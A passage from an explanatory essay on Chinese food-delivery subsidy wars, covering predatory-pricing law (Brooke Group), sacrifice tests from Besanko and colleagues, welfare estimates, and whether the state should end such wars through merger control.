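The government has since asked for much the same restraint itself. Zhang and Song, two critics of the policy writing in ProMarket in 2026, report that the government has intervened against price wars in many industries since July 2025. Its slogan is fighting "involution", meaning competition that exhausts everyone and improves nothing. Makers of electric cars, cement and solar glass responded eagerly, as did the delivery platforms. Zhang and Song see this as a sign that firms expect the authorities to tolerate collusion. But, like the delivery companies' support for the draft subsidy rules, it may show only that the firms wanted their rivals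 to stop too.

### When is a low price illegal?

Competition law can also forbid the subsidies themselves, if they amount to predatory pricing. The leading American case is *Brooke Group Ltd. v. Brown & Williamson Tobacco Corp.*, which the U.S. Supreme Court decided in 1993. Liggett, which sold cheap generic cigarettes, accused its larger rival Brown & Williamson of selling generics below cost. It claimed that Brown & Williamson wanted to force up the price of generics, which were taking sales from expensive brands, rather than to drive Liggett out of the market.

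A jury awarded Liggett $49.6 million, which the trial court tripled and then overturned. The Supreme Court agreed that Liggett should lose. It held that a plaintiff claiming predatory pricing must prove that the seller's price was below an appropriate measure of its own costs, and that the seller had a realistic prospect of recouping its losses through higher prices later. The Court reasoned that without recoupment, buyers benefit from the lower prices.

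In the worked example, a subsidy of 6 leaves the firm with a profit of 4 per customer, so the subsidy passes the cost test no matter how much it harms the firm's rival. A subsidy of 12 fails the test, and whether it is illegal then depends on how the firm expects to recover its losses.

A firm that uses profits from other businesses to fund an endless price war never raises its price in this market, so it never recoups its losses and the subsidy is legal under the American test. A firm that waits for a truce does hope to raise its price, but the Court called tacit coordination "the least likely means of recouping predatory losses". One reason was that rivals can easily misread each other's signals. Another was that Brown & Williamson had only 11 to 12 per cent of the cigarette market. For it to recover each $1 it lost, the industry would have had to earn about $9 in extra profit, of which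 about $8 would have gone to competitors that had risked nothing.

That second reason is weaker when two firms of equal size both lose money. Each firm needs the industry to earn only $2 for every $1 the firm loses, and the other dollar repays its rival's losses. The Court's test therefore suits a single aggressor better than a subsidy war. Even so, returning to ordinary prices would not count as recoupment, because the later price must be above the competitive level.

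The cost test is also hard to apply to a delivery app because the app earns money from restaurants as well as diners. As with Meituan's 2021 results, the outcome can depend on whether a court counts the restaurants' payments.

The ruling also protects some of the threats that support a truce. The Court said it would be illogical to condemn a firm for cutting its price to a competitive level to show a maverick that undercutting does not pay. Such a price cut is the punishment in a trigger strategy. The Court accepted that it might eventually restore high prices, but thought banning it would keep them high in the meantime.

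### Testing for a sacrifice

Courts often ask whether a firm gave up profit now to earn more after its rival had gone. But an honest firm may do the same for other reasons, such as gaining experience that lowers its costs. Besanko, Doraszelski and Kryukov (2019), in *Sacrifice tests for predation in a dynamic pricing model*, build five tests that separate these motives in different ways. Each test leaves certain gains out of the firm's calculation and checks whether the firm would then have done better to charge more.

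The broadest test leaves out every future gain, and it nearly matches the American cost test when products are almost identical. Another test leaves out only the gain from keeping the rival weak, which is the advantage-denying motive.

The other three concern the rival's exit in the current period. The first, based on a definition by Ordover and Willig, assumes that the rival is certain to stay. The second, based on Cabral and Riordan's definition, assumes that the price cannot change the rival's chance of leaving. The third and narrowest leaves out only the gain from making the rival more likely to leave.

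In the earlier pricing example, the firm charges 4 for a unit that costs 10. If its markup stays at 2, the firm would have to charge 12 under the broadest test. It would have to charge 7 under the test that leaves out the advantage-denying motive, because that motive had lowered the price by 3. The exit tests would allow the price of 4 if neither firm's chance of leaving the market depends on the sale.

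The pattern is the same in the computed market. In the accommodative equilibrium, the opening price of 5.05 fails the two broader tests but passes the three exit tests. In the aggressive equilibrium, the opening price of −34.78 fails all five.

Some prices that look harmless also fail the broader tests. A fully experienced firm that charges 5.32 for a unit costing 3.25 fails both, because it would charge even more if it did not care about its rival's progress. The weaker firm can fail as well as the leader, so both sides in a subsidy war could be found guilty, whereas competition authorities usually investigate only dominant firms.

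### What buyers lose when the war ends

The 2014 paper by Besanko and colleagues estimates what would happen if a regulator could make firms ignore some of these motives. The table gives averages across markets that differ in how fast firms learn and how similar their products are.

| | No rule | Firms ignore all future gains | Firms ignore gains from keeping the rival weak | Firms ignore gains from making exit more likely |
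|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-run price | 6.71 | 5.92 | 5.89 | 6.43 |
| Buyers' total discounted gains | 123.6 | 70.0 | 121.3 | 122.1 |
| Total gains of buyers and firms | 156.5 | 142.0 | 157.6 | 156.7 |

Every rule lowers the long-run price, because fewer markets end up with a single firm, but leaves buyers worse off in total, because they lose the early subsidies. The broadest rule reduces buyers' gains by 43 per cent, since it removes even the price cuts that firms make to lower their own costs. The narrower rules reduce buyers' gains by much less and slightly raise the combined gains of buyers and firms.

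A narrow rule can also fail to prevent a monopoly. In the main example, the rule that leaves out only gains from the rival's exit still allows an aggressive equilibrium. Early subsidies are smaller, but later buyers still usually face one seller. The long-run price falls from 8.26 to 8.19, and buyers' total gains fall from 104 to 98.

These results assume a regulator that knows every firm's motives, and they vary between markets. The narrow rule tended to help when costs fell by 25 per cent with each doubling of experience and to do harm when they fell by 30 per cent. Besanko and colleagues suggest that authorities could instead influence what firms expect. If clear guidelines and prominent cases convinced them that driving out a rival would be unprofitable, firms would have less reason to try it.

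The trade-off is simpler in a market without learning. In the worked example, ending a subsidy of 6 costs each buyer 6 a month and gives the firms the same amount, as long as people order as often as before. Society gains if the subsidy was producing orders that people hardly wanted. Someone who values a milk tea at 4, but orders it because it is almost free, uses up 10 of ingredients and delivery and wastes 6. But if the price after the war is too high, society loses orders worth making. At a price of 16, someone who values the tea at 13 goes without it, although it costs only 10 to supply.

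### Should the state end a subsidy war?

The best reason to intervene is that the firms cannot stop on their own, while others pay part of the bill. China's revised Anti-Unfair Competition Law, in force since October 2025, partly addresses the harm to those others. According to Zhang and Song, it forbids platforms from forcing merchants to sell below cost and large companies from imposing clearly unreasonable terms on small ones. They believe lawmakers saw heavy subsidies as a hidden form of such force. The law's wording is narrower, since a platform that pays for the whole discount does not obviously force a restaurant to do anything.

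The government also hopes that firms will put the money they save into innovation. Zhang and Song see some basis for this in China, where firms copy each other's business models quickly and weak patent protection gives them less reason to invent. But they point out that the government has not explained what innovation it expects from food delivery. A firm no longer in a price war may keep the extra profit instead of spending it on research.

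They mainly object that the policy could encourage collusion and protect established firms. A strict limit on subsidies would have made JD.com's entry into food delivery much harder. The Supreme Court similarly feared that lawsuits could become "a tool for keeping prices high".

The two sides disagree mainly about what happens after the war. If prices settle close to cost, buyers lose little beyond a temporary bargain, and restaurants stop paying for discounts they did not want. If the remaining firms can charge what they like, the state has ended the low prices that buyers enjoyed. A ban on making restaurants pay for discounts is therefore easier to defend than a limit on platforms' own spending, because it removes one of the war's main harms to outsiders and still lets an entrant offer low prices.

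Stricter merger control could also shorten wars without setting any price. Suppose the firms pay 12 per customer, and each month there is a 0.25 chance of a merger in which each customer is valued at 100. The calculation is the same as for the firm waiting for a truce. Stopping for a month saves a firm 12 and loses it 13.0, so it keeps paying. If the firm expects regulators to block half of such mergers, the monthly chance falls to 0.125 and the loss to 9.1, so it gains by stopping alone.

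For this to work, firms have to expect the regulator to act before the merger takes effect. In Singapore, the CCCS wrote to Uber and Grab about its merger rules 17 days before they completed their deal. They went ahead anyway and immediately began transferring the business, which made the deal practically impossible to undo.
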